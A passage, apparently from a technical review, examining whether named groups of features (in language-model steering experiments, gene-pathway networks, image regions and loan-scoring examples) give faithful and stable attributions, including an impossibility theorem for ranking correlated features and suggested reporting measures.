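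|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states (2,450 pairs) | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| Books (90) | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Products (132) | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Paintings (90) | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

"Best variant" is the best result for each pair among the seven combinations of the named groups that Birardi and Paulo tried, such as the state alone or the state and the capital. They also searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. The random control got the same strength search and the best of three draws, but had no combinations to choose from. The best single combination for states succeeded on 43.6% of pairs at the default strength, so a large part of the 72.8% comes from choosing a combination for each pair.

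The fixed settings give a fairer comparison, because named and random groups both use all the features at the default strength. Named groups still succeed more often in every domain, but by a much smaller margin. The two random figures for states are hard to reconcile, because the best of three draws can't succeed less often than the average draw. If 4.6% is the correct average, the best of three could reach at most 13.8% before any tuning, which is still far below the named groups.

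Paintings are the weakest case. The influence control covers only 56 of those 90 pairs. Only the named groups succeeded on eight of these, and only the influential features succeeded on three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An experiment with Dallas as the only target shows how much the labels contribute. Swaps from the other 49 states succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with groups made by a person. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the person's 22 features, none succeeded. Using the 100 most influential features instead, six succeeded. In an earlier version of the experiment, the influential features were also given the automatic labels and choice of combinations, and the top 200 then did as well as the named groups. So the most influential features fail on their own largely because they are all amplified at once, and the labels help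 by showing which features to leave out.

At the fixed settings, the random groups also removed the original answer for 83% of state pairs, compared with 93% for the named groups. In the other three domains, they removed it more often than the named groups did. A test that only checks whether the right answer disappears therefore gives poor evidence for a group. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the rise in the right answer after doubling a group is more informative than the fall after suppressing it.

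### When related groups work against each other

Among the seven combinations in the books test, amplifying the groups for the new book and its author succeeded on 66.7% of pairs at the default strength. Adding the group for the character cut this to 5.6%. The model doesn't use the groups for Katniss Everdeen, *The Hunger Games* and Suzanne Collins as a unit, although someone sorting features by meaning could easily put all three under one heading.

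The same pattern holds across the four domains. On its own, the group for the thing named in the prompt succeeded 4.8% of the time on average, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate step and 24.7% for the answer. Birardi and Paulo explain that features for the prompt reflect the model's input, while the other two groups reflect what it should produce.

A single group can also have a sensible label but not the effect a reader would expect from it. Amplifying the company group for Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets, moved the model towards the product name "Rift" instead of the founder, Palmer Luckey, even though the group was about Oculus, as its label implied.

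These results cover one model and simple two-step facts. Birardi and Paulo didn't test other ways of grouping features, because they saw no standard method to compare with. Their controls show that the named groups carry a lot of information about the model, but another division of the same features might work better.

### Gene pathways and random pathways

Biologists have tested named groups of input features much more often. Genes that take part in the same process form a pathway, and public databases such as Reactome and KEGG list the genes in each one. Many neural networks for medical prediction connect each gene only to units that represent its pathways. A researcher can then see from the network which pathways mattered.

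*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such networks with versions that replaced the real connections between genes and pathways with the same number of random ones. Matching the number matters because removing connections can improve a network by itself, particularly when there are thousands of genes and only a few hundred patients. Each version was run 20 times.

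Three networks did significantly better with random pathways than with the real ones, and none did significantly worse. The margins were small, for example 0.897 against 0.892 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test on five networks with 30 different randomisations and found that the original randomisation hadn't been a lucky one.

Other studies mostly agree. *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance* (2023) randomly assigned genes to pseudo-pathways the same sizes as KEGG's and found comparable accuracy on cells the models hadn't seen. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023) found that KEGG connections were no better than random ones for predicting inflammatory bowel disease. However, only a third of the genes in that dataset belonged to any KEGG pathway, so the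 groups left out most of the possible evidence. *DeePathNet* (2024) found that real pathways helped to classify breast cancer subtypes but made little difference to predicting drug response or cancer type.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues, 2026), which predicts four cognitive test scores from blood samples. Its network links genetic variants to chemical marks on DNA, then to gene activity and pathways. Shuffling these links while keeping their number the same clearly increased the squared error on two of the four tests. On the other two, the shuffled network's error was closer to the original's.

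The evidence is thin, though. The final test set had only 136 people, and the significance tests compare ten training runs on those same people, so they don't account for who was in the test set by chance. Some of the networks with altered links also had slightly lower absolute errors than the original on three of the four tests. The shuffle disrupted other links as well as the pathways, so the benefit may have come from those other links.

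These studies show that good accuracy can't support the claim that a named pathway mattered. If someone put the real pathway names on the units of a randomised network, the names would be false, but the network would usually predict just as well. This equal accuracy doesn't prove that the genes in a pathway have unrelated effects, because a network with many random groups can still pass every informative gene on to the output and learn to use it there.

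Checking the explanations against known biology doesn't solve this. In one of Caranzano and colleagues' comparisons, 21 of the real network's 100 highest-ranked features had known links to tumours, compared with 20 of the randomised network's. Individual genes evidently carry enough signal for a network to find them without correct groups.

### Whether pathway scores stay the same after retraining

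If a pathway's members have a real common effect, its importance should also stay similar when the network is retrained on the same data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times from different random starting weights. P-NET has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways and predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. Accuracy was similar each time and many importance scores were stable, but in two of the layers the unit ranked first in the published network typically came second in the retrained ones. In another network, DTox, the correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

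*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a review of such networks, links this instability to small samples. *CellGO* (2023), a network that recognises cell types, is more stable. Its scores for pairs of a gene and a biological term had a median correlation of 0.785 between training runs, or 0.904 for the highest-ranked pairs. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025), by Miller, Roman and colleagues in the group behind P-NET, found in simulations that rankings of genes were more stable when the network predicted well, and that genes with a planted effect rose to the top. The simulations did not test whether the pathways grouped genes correctly.

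Importance scores can be stable across training runs and still be wrong. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on shuffled diagnoses, which left nothing real to learn, and the pathway scores were again similar across runs. These scores correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data. Much of a unit's importance seems to come from its position in the network, because units that receive input from more of the network tend to score higher. A bank could similarly mistake the effect of group size for real importance when it compares a group of 40 columns with a group of three.

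One proposed correction compares each score with the score from shuffled diagnoses. When P-NET was trained separately on four types of cancer, the raw scores correlated at between 0.55 and 0.83, which made it look as if the same genes and pathways mattered in each. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. A developer who reports named groups with weights would need both this correction, which tests whether a group's score reflects the data at all, and a matched random control like the one for P-NET's connections, which tests whether the groups help prediction.

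### Objects in images

Explanations that group pixels by meaning use the outlines of objects or their parts, such as a bird's wing. The usual alternative is LIME's superpixels. A fair comparison would use segments of the same area for both, because hiding a larger part of an image usually changes the prediction more.

Without object outlines, Mehrotra and colleagues' method usually did slightly worse on bird photographs. But this comparison didn't include a control with arbitrary outlines of equal size, so part of the outlines' benefit may come from keeping neighbouring pixels together.

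### Meaning against function

None of these experiments tests whether named groups or functional groups better predict the effect of an intervention. Arora and colleagues compared only functional groupings, and Swamy and colleagues compared only groupings based on human categories or GPT-4's judgement.

Cao and colleagues come closest. They measure the similarity of two features by the contexts that activate them. Each context $p$ has a vector $z_p$, taken from the language model's internal state, and a weight that depends on how strongly the feature responds there. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

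$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit that far. Suppose one feature responds equally at points 0 and 2 on a line, and another responds only at point 1. Their average positions are the same, but moving the weights costs 1, so the measure keeps the two features apart.

They grouped 50 features into five supernodes using several methods, including this distance, a language model's choice of related features, and attribution patching, which estimates how much one feature affects another. A language model described each group from half its members and then had to pick out the other half. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.605 for the distance, 0.582 for the language model's choice and 0.503 for attribution patching. On GPT-2 Small, they were 0.688, 0.654 and 0.639, in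 the same order.

So groups based on meaning are easier to recognise from a description. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that they are more faithful. Attribution patching is also a poor example of grouping by function, because it connects features that influence each other, such as "Dallas" and "Texas", even if they have different functions.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Cao and colleagues tested effects by replacing features in one layer with their closest matches in another and measuring the language model's error in predicting text. They compared their context-based distance with an older method that matches features by their decoder vectors. These vectors describe what each feature adds to the network's internal state, so the older method is closer to a measure of function. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, a language model judged 58.6% of the matches by context to be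 similar in meaning, but only 17.2% of the matches by decoder vector. The prediction error was 2.7478 with either method.

The results appear to show that features with different meanings can replace each other about as well as features with similar meanings, but the test may be too insensitive to detect a difference, because errors for all the methods on Gemma were nearly identical. On GPT-2, between layers 5 and 11, matching features by context gave an error of 3.806, matching by decoder vector gave 3.800, and matching by attribution patching gave 3.955. In that case, similarity of meaning was a better guide than attribution patching, but no better than similarity of decoder vectors, which are what the features add to the network.

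A direct test would divide one trained model's features into groups by meaning, by function and at random, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same each time. Researchers would form the functional groups on one set of inputs and test all three groupings on another, because testing on the same inputs would favor the functional groups. They would mask or replace some features in each group and measure how well the effects predict those of masking or replacing the rest. For a loan model with two hundred columns, this would require only modest computing and no access to the model's internals.

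## Whether one weight can represent a whole group

A bank that has settled on its groups still has to replace the separate effects of each group's members with one number. The loan score $2R - 2L + S$ is small enough to show what this loses. Take an applicant with a repaid loan, a late payment and a good salary, so that all three features are 1, and use 0 as the baseline. The score is 1, to which $R$ contributes 2, $L$ contributes −2 and $S$ contributes 1. The developer can sort the three features into groups in five ways:

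| Groups | Group contributions |
|---|---|
| {R}, {L}, {S} | 2, −2, 1 |
| {R, L}, {S} | 0, 1 |
| {R, S}, {L} | 3, −2 |
| {L, S}, {R} | −1, 2 |
| {R, L, S} | 1 |

All five lists are exact and add up to 1, and masking and Shapley values give the same weights because the features don't interact. But an applicant who gets the second list is told that repayment history made no difference and doesn't see the two largest effects. Without the late payment, the score would have been 3. The third list shows the late payment clearly, but nobody sorting columns by meaning would group repaid loans with salary.

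The weight of zero is accurate for the group as a whole, because masking the entire repayment history leaves the score at 1. It misleads only someone who wants to know about the individual features. An applicant usually does, because people can avoid a late payment but can't erase their whole repayment history.

A group weight can avoid part of this problem. With the group score $H = R - L$, the model is exactly $2H + S$. This applicant has $H = 0$, so the group contributes 0, but the weight of 2 still shows that repayment history matters. If the developer instead scores the group as $R + L$ and fits a linear surrogate to all eight possible applicants, the group's weight is 0 because the effects of $R$ and $L$ cancel. One weight can represent a group exactly only if the members affect the output through a single score and the developer has found that score.

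Cancellation can also mislead an auditor who compares two populations. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) points out that disparities in individual features can cancel and leave no overall gap. Suppose 70% of one population have a repaid loan and 70% have a late payment, compared with 30% for each in the other. Repaid loans favour the first population by 0.8 points on average and late payments favour the second by 0.8, so the group "repayment history" shows no difference.

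### Absolute values before or after adding

Developers who average absolute contributions for a global explanation can take the absolute value before or after summing a group's members. Suppose $R$, $L$ and $S$ are independent, each is 1 for half of all applicants, and contributions are measured relative to the average. Then $R$ and $L$ each contribute +1 or −1, and $S$ contributes +0.5 or −0.5.

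| Rule | Repayment history | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values, then add the members | 2 | 0.5 |
| Add the members, then take the absolute value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take absolute values, then average the members | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average the signed contributions | 0 | 0 |

Repayment history is four times as important as salary by the first rule and twice as important by the second. All of these rules except the last are in use. *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025* adds up the members' values for each inspection and then averages the absolute values of those totals. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing groups of features in patient data, averages the members' mean absolute SHAP values.

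The second rule depends on how the members vary together. In the loan example, the group's importance is twice the share of applicants for whom $R$ and $L$ differ. If a repaid loan always goes with a clean record, that share is 100% and the importance is 2. If $R$ and $L$ are equal for three-quarters of applicants, the importance is 0.5, the same as salary. The first rule gives 2 in every case. So two banks using the second rule on the same model could correctly publish different importances for repayment history because their customers differ.

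Bosschieter and colleagues, who recommend the second rule, observed this effect in a simulation where the label depended only on whether feature $x$ exceeded feature $z$. When $x$ and $z$ were strongly correlated, the pair's importance was lower than that of either feature alone, and it approached zero as the correlation approached 1. They suggest comparing each group's importance with that of all features together. This helps in the simulation because the pair accounts for 100%, but the percentages don't add up to 100 across groups. In the loan example, the importance of all three features together is 1.25, so repayment history gets 80% and salary gets 40%.

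### Large groups and small ones

Fifty features worth 0.05 each add up to 2.5, which outweighs a single feature worth 1. Bosschieter and colleagues argue that adding contributions before taking absolute values prevents a group from looking important merely because it is large. This is partly right. If the fifty contributions are independent and each is equally likely to be +0.05 or −0.05, they mostly cancel, and the group's importance is about 0.28. If they all rise and fall together, it is 2.5. That figure accurately reflects how far the group moves the output, but it doesn't mean that any one of the fifty features matters much.

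In one of their comparisons, from a model that predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, a group of neighbourhood measures, including household income, education and walkability, had about eight times the importance of race. But the group has at least eight members, and race is one feature. The result supports a claim about neighbourhood conditions taken together, but it doesn't show that a typical neighbourhood measure matters more than race.

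Averaging over a group's members removes the advantage of being large, but it penalises groups that include features that contribute nothing. A group with one feature worth 1 and 49 worth 0 has an average of 0.02, which is lower than that of a pair of features worth 0.05 each. Anyone could also lower a group's average by adding useless features to it.

Publishing both a group's total attribution and its attribution per feature is a sensible compromise. Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Uribe-Díaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Social and Environmental Determinants Show Greater Predictive Attribution than Health Behaviours*. They used 151 features from a Chilean health survey, grouped into named domains, to predict how many chronic conditions people have, after allowing for age. Social isolation and support received 23.1% of the summed attribution, neighbourhood environment 20.9%, socio-economic position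 20.3% and health behaviours 12.0%. Health behaviours also had the lowest attribution per feature of the main domains, so their low total wasn't due to having few features.

Even so, one figure per domain didn't describe everyone. Among people aged 15 to 44, health behaviours received the largest summed share, at 20.9%. The model explained only about 12% of the variation left after accounting for age, so these are shares of a rather weak prediction.

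A developer can find out how much of a group's importance comes from its size or position by training the model on data where every feature is equally informative. Esser-Skala and Fortelny did this with P-NET by making every input match the diagnosis perfectly. Some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across 50 trained networks.

### Features that carry the same information

The best argument for giving a group one number is that when features duplicate each other, only their total weight is stable. Suppose a bank has two identical salary columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Coefficients of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all add up to 2 and give the same prediction for every applicant, so the split depends on the training method rather than the data. Lasso, a form of regression that drops redundant features, tends to keep one column, while the additive models that Bosschieter and colleagues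 use split the effect evenly.

Coefficients of (5, −3) would also give the same predictions. If the columns take the values 1 and −1, adding first gives all four models an importance of 2, but taking absolute values first gives this one 8. So adding first suits duplicates, even though it hides the opposite effects of repaid loans and late payments. The cases differ because two copies can't vary separately, whereas an applicant can have a repaid loan with or without a late payment. Near-copies fall in between. If the two salary columns disagree for a few applicants, the model with (5, −3) gives those applicants extreme scores, and the bank should know about it.

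In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimated effects with opposite signs for the same feature group in a model that ranks images on Pinterest. The model uses some features in two places. The researchers estimated each place's effect on accuracy by shuffling features in 20 random orders. The estimate for this group was +0.080% in one place and −0.050% in the other. Because the two copies always carried the same shuffled values, only their joint effect was well defined.

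Some measures have the opposite problem and give duplicates no credit, as retraining did for the near-identical groups that Au and colleagues tested. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds to all the other parts, so two identical parts both score zero. Scoring the pair as one unit would restore the credit.

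*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that when many features are weak and correlated, their individual scores may be less stable or less meaningful than the score of the whole group. In a study of depressive symptoms in adolescents, Bosschieter and colleagues found that "life and trauma events" was the most important of nine groups, although many of its members had low scores. The most important single feature, emotional stability, was in another group.

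### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, turns the argument about duplicates into a theorem: no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value. The three properties have specific meanings here:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
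- It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. (This is unrelated to contributions adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ is more important and a model $f'$ in which $k$ is. A complete ranking has to rank one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ has to rank $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The same paper checks the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

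Everything therefore depends on whether training really produces both kinds of model. It does if the data and the training method treat the two features symmetrically, because swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate. If the features have unequal effects, the assumption can fail. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders:

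| Correlation | Equal effects | Coefficients differ by 0.2 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The exact thresholds are uncertain. The table gives a reversal rate of 48% when the coefficients differ by 0.2, but a finer test in the same paper, also at a correlation of 0.9, found no reversals once they differed by that much. The first column also has less to do with correlation than it seems, because chance differences in training could make even two uncorrelated features with equal effects change places. Correlation matters most in the other columns, where the order keeps changing even though one feature has a larger effect.

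The paper's main example is a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. In the worst case, according to the paper, the main reason given for a refusal could change about half the time when the lender retrains the model. In its worked example of refusal notices, 28% of the reasons changed at a correlation of 0.9, and none changed between 0.5 and 0.7. Still, in its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

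The remedy is to stop ranking features that training can't separate. The developer trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and reports two features as tied if their averages differ by less than about two standard errors. A refusal notice could then give income and the debt ratio jointly as the main reasons. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models cut reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. But in a breast cancer dataset, tumour perimeter and area still changed places 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50.

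These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which isn't necessarily what the deployed model does. If the deployed model has coefficients of (2, 0) for the two salary columns, it ignores the second. Reporting the columns as tied hides this from an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second column fails. The paper acknowledges this and recommends giving people who are debugging the model its own values, with a warning. The group total has an advantage over both the averages and the deployed model's individual values, because it is 2 in the deployed model and in every retrained one.

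The theorem supports groups of correlated features, which need not be similar in meaning. Its lending examples pair income with the debt ratio, and postal code with income bracket. Someone grouping by meaning would probably put postal code under "address" and income under "finances". Retraining could then move importance from one group to the other, making both group totals unstable. Repaid loans and late payments are similar in meaning but may be only weakly correlated, in which case stability doesn't require a joint number for them.

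Overlapping groups don't solve this. In a simulation in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026), three groups shared the same predictive features, and each also had features of its own. One method gave all three groups the same importance score. The scores were correct for each group separately but didn't show what distinguished the groups.

### Effects that depend on another group

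One number per group also can't separately show effects that arise only when two groups combine. Suppose the bank adds 2 points for applicants who have both a repaid loan and a good salary, so the score is $2R - 2L + S + 2RS$. An applicant with all three features at 1 now scores 3. Repayment history alone would give 0, salary alone would give 1, and the combination adds 2. Group Shapley values split those 2 points equally, giving 1 for repayment history and 2 for salary. These add up to 3, but they don't show that repayment history helps this applicant only because the salary is good. Listing 0 for repayment history, 1 for salary and 2 for their interaction would show this.

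Such effects can even give an important group a Shapley value near zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that this can happen to a feature that influences a decision, because its effects can cancel across the subsets it joins. For example, a fraud detector might output 1, flagging an application, if exactly one of two sets of documents gives a foreign address. If both sets do, the output is 0. Changing either set to a domestic address would raise the output to 1, yet each set's Shapley value is 0. Starting from domestic addresses in both sets, restoring a set's foreign address adds 1 if it is restored first and subtracts 1 if it is restored second.

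Arun and colleagues measured how much interactions matter. They took 189 feature groups that seemed useless or harmful to one of the Pinterest model's predictions, since shuffling any one of them left accuracy the same or slightly better. The separate gains added up to 6.554%, but shuffling all the groups together produced a gain of only 3.084%. For predicting whether a user will click through, the separate effects added up to a loss of 10.698%, but the joint effect was a gain of 1.996%.

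The total was nevertheless precise, averaging 3.079% over the 20 random orders with a standard error of 0.008%. The effects of individual groups were far less certain. Of the 176 groups with a positive score on their own, only 53 kept a positive effect in every order. So a developer can be confident about the combined effect of a large set of features without knowing how much each group contributes.

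### What to report beside the weight

A developer can warn readers about most of these problems with a few extra figures. The cheapest measures how far the members of a group push in the same direction. If $\phi_{tj}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ for applicant $t$, the sign agreement of group $G$ is

$$A_G = \frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_{j \in G} \phi_{tj}\big|}{\sum_t \sum_{j \in G} |\phi_{tj}|}$$

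which is the importance with absolute values taken last, divided by the importance with absolute values taken first. It is 1 if the members never oppose each other and 0 if they always cancel. For repayment history, it is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5, over all applicants, and 0 for the applicant with both a repaid loan and a late payment. A low figure tells the reader to look at the members separately.

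*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a group score from a similar ratio, but gives two formulas for it that produce the same result only when all the members' contributions have the same sign. If the members contribute +3 and −1, one formula gives 1, the highest possible score, despite the opposite signs, while the other gives 0.75. The paper's ratio also compares the features' values with the model's output without altering any inputs, so a feature the model doesn't use can score well because it is correlated with one the model does use. Applying the ratio to attributions avoids this problem if the attributions are faithful.

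Readers also need to know how much the number varies, which it can do in several ways. One is across applicants. In the loan example, repayment history contributes −2 for a quarter of applicants, 0 for half and 2 for a quarter, but readers can't tell this from an average of 1.

Another comes from randomness in the explanation method. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run the method 50 times on the same case and treat each feature's scores as a distribution. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separation is

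$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. They trust the ranking from the top down, as far as the features remain separated by more than a chosen threshold. The same procedure would work for group scores. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave practically the same values every time and so achieved perfect separation. But this test keeps the model fixed, so it can't detect the reversals that *The Attribution Impossibility* describes.

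The developer has to retrain the model to detect those. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. For each pair, it calculated the overlap between the top-five lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model, but only 0.38 for a neural network, whose lists typically shared two or three features. Different kinds of model also disagreed substantially about which features mattered most, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

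A group's weight also depends on how it is measured. Bosschieter and colleagues ranked "neuropsychological battery" third among the groups in the depression study, while grouped permutation put it fifth and an earlier permutation study put it seventh. They prefer third place because it fits the medical literature, but that makes the ranking plausible, not necessarily faithful to the model. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) explains average fares in two ways, by adding up the Shapley values of each group's members and by treating each group as one player. The two answers differed by 39% of the average fare.

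### Results under other groupings

The features in the loan example can be grouped in only five ways, but ten features can be grouped in 115,975. A developer who tries many groupings can probably find one that hides a feature's influence by pairing it with a feature that offsets it, much as Hwang and colleagues hid the importance of age by changing how it was encoded. Publishing results for a few other reasonable groupings makes this harder.

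Published tests of how the choice of groups affects explanations mostly concern images. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained one classifier of scanned documents with LIME, using nine ways of dividing the page into regions. Here are six of them:

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of the surrogate ($R^2$) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
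|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Superpixels (SLIC) | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

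The classifier is the same in every row, so the differences come from the regions. Boxes around text did best in both the insertion and deletion tests. Adding the rest of the page as a single extra region gave the highest-fidelity surrogate of all nine, but the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score, so fidelity alone would have been a poor basis for choosing regions here.

Regions based on text also revealed that the classifier was using identification codes printed on the documents as a shortcut, which superpixels often obscured. This is good evidence that meaningful groups can help people find a real fault, but weaker evidence that meaning made the explanations more stable, because the number and size of the regions changed too. The 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the content of the page, gave the most consistent rankings.

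*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) tried three ways of dividing the sequence of events in a business process into segments before computing SHAP values. All three passed its masking tests, but the two that merged events into coherent segments gave slightly less faithful explanations than treating each event separately.

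Direct measurements seem to be missing for table columns, but one could be added to *Machine learning for smell*, which predicts how strong a molecule smells. It merges correlated chemical features into 131 groups and adds up the SHAP values in each. The correlation threshold of 0.75 was chosen because it gave the best-separated clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.33. That choice depends only on the features' values, so it can't show whether the most important groups would stay the same at 0.7 or 0.8. Checking would take little work, because the SHAP values for the individual features already exist and the developer would only have to add them up again.
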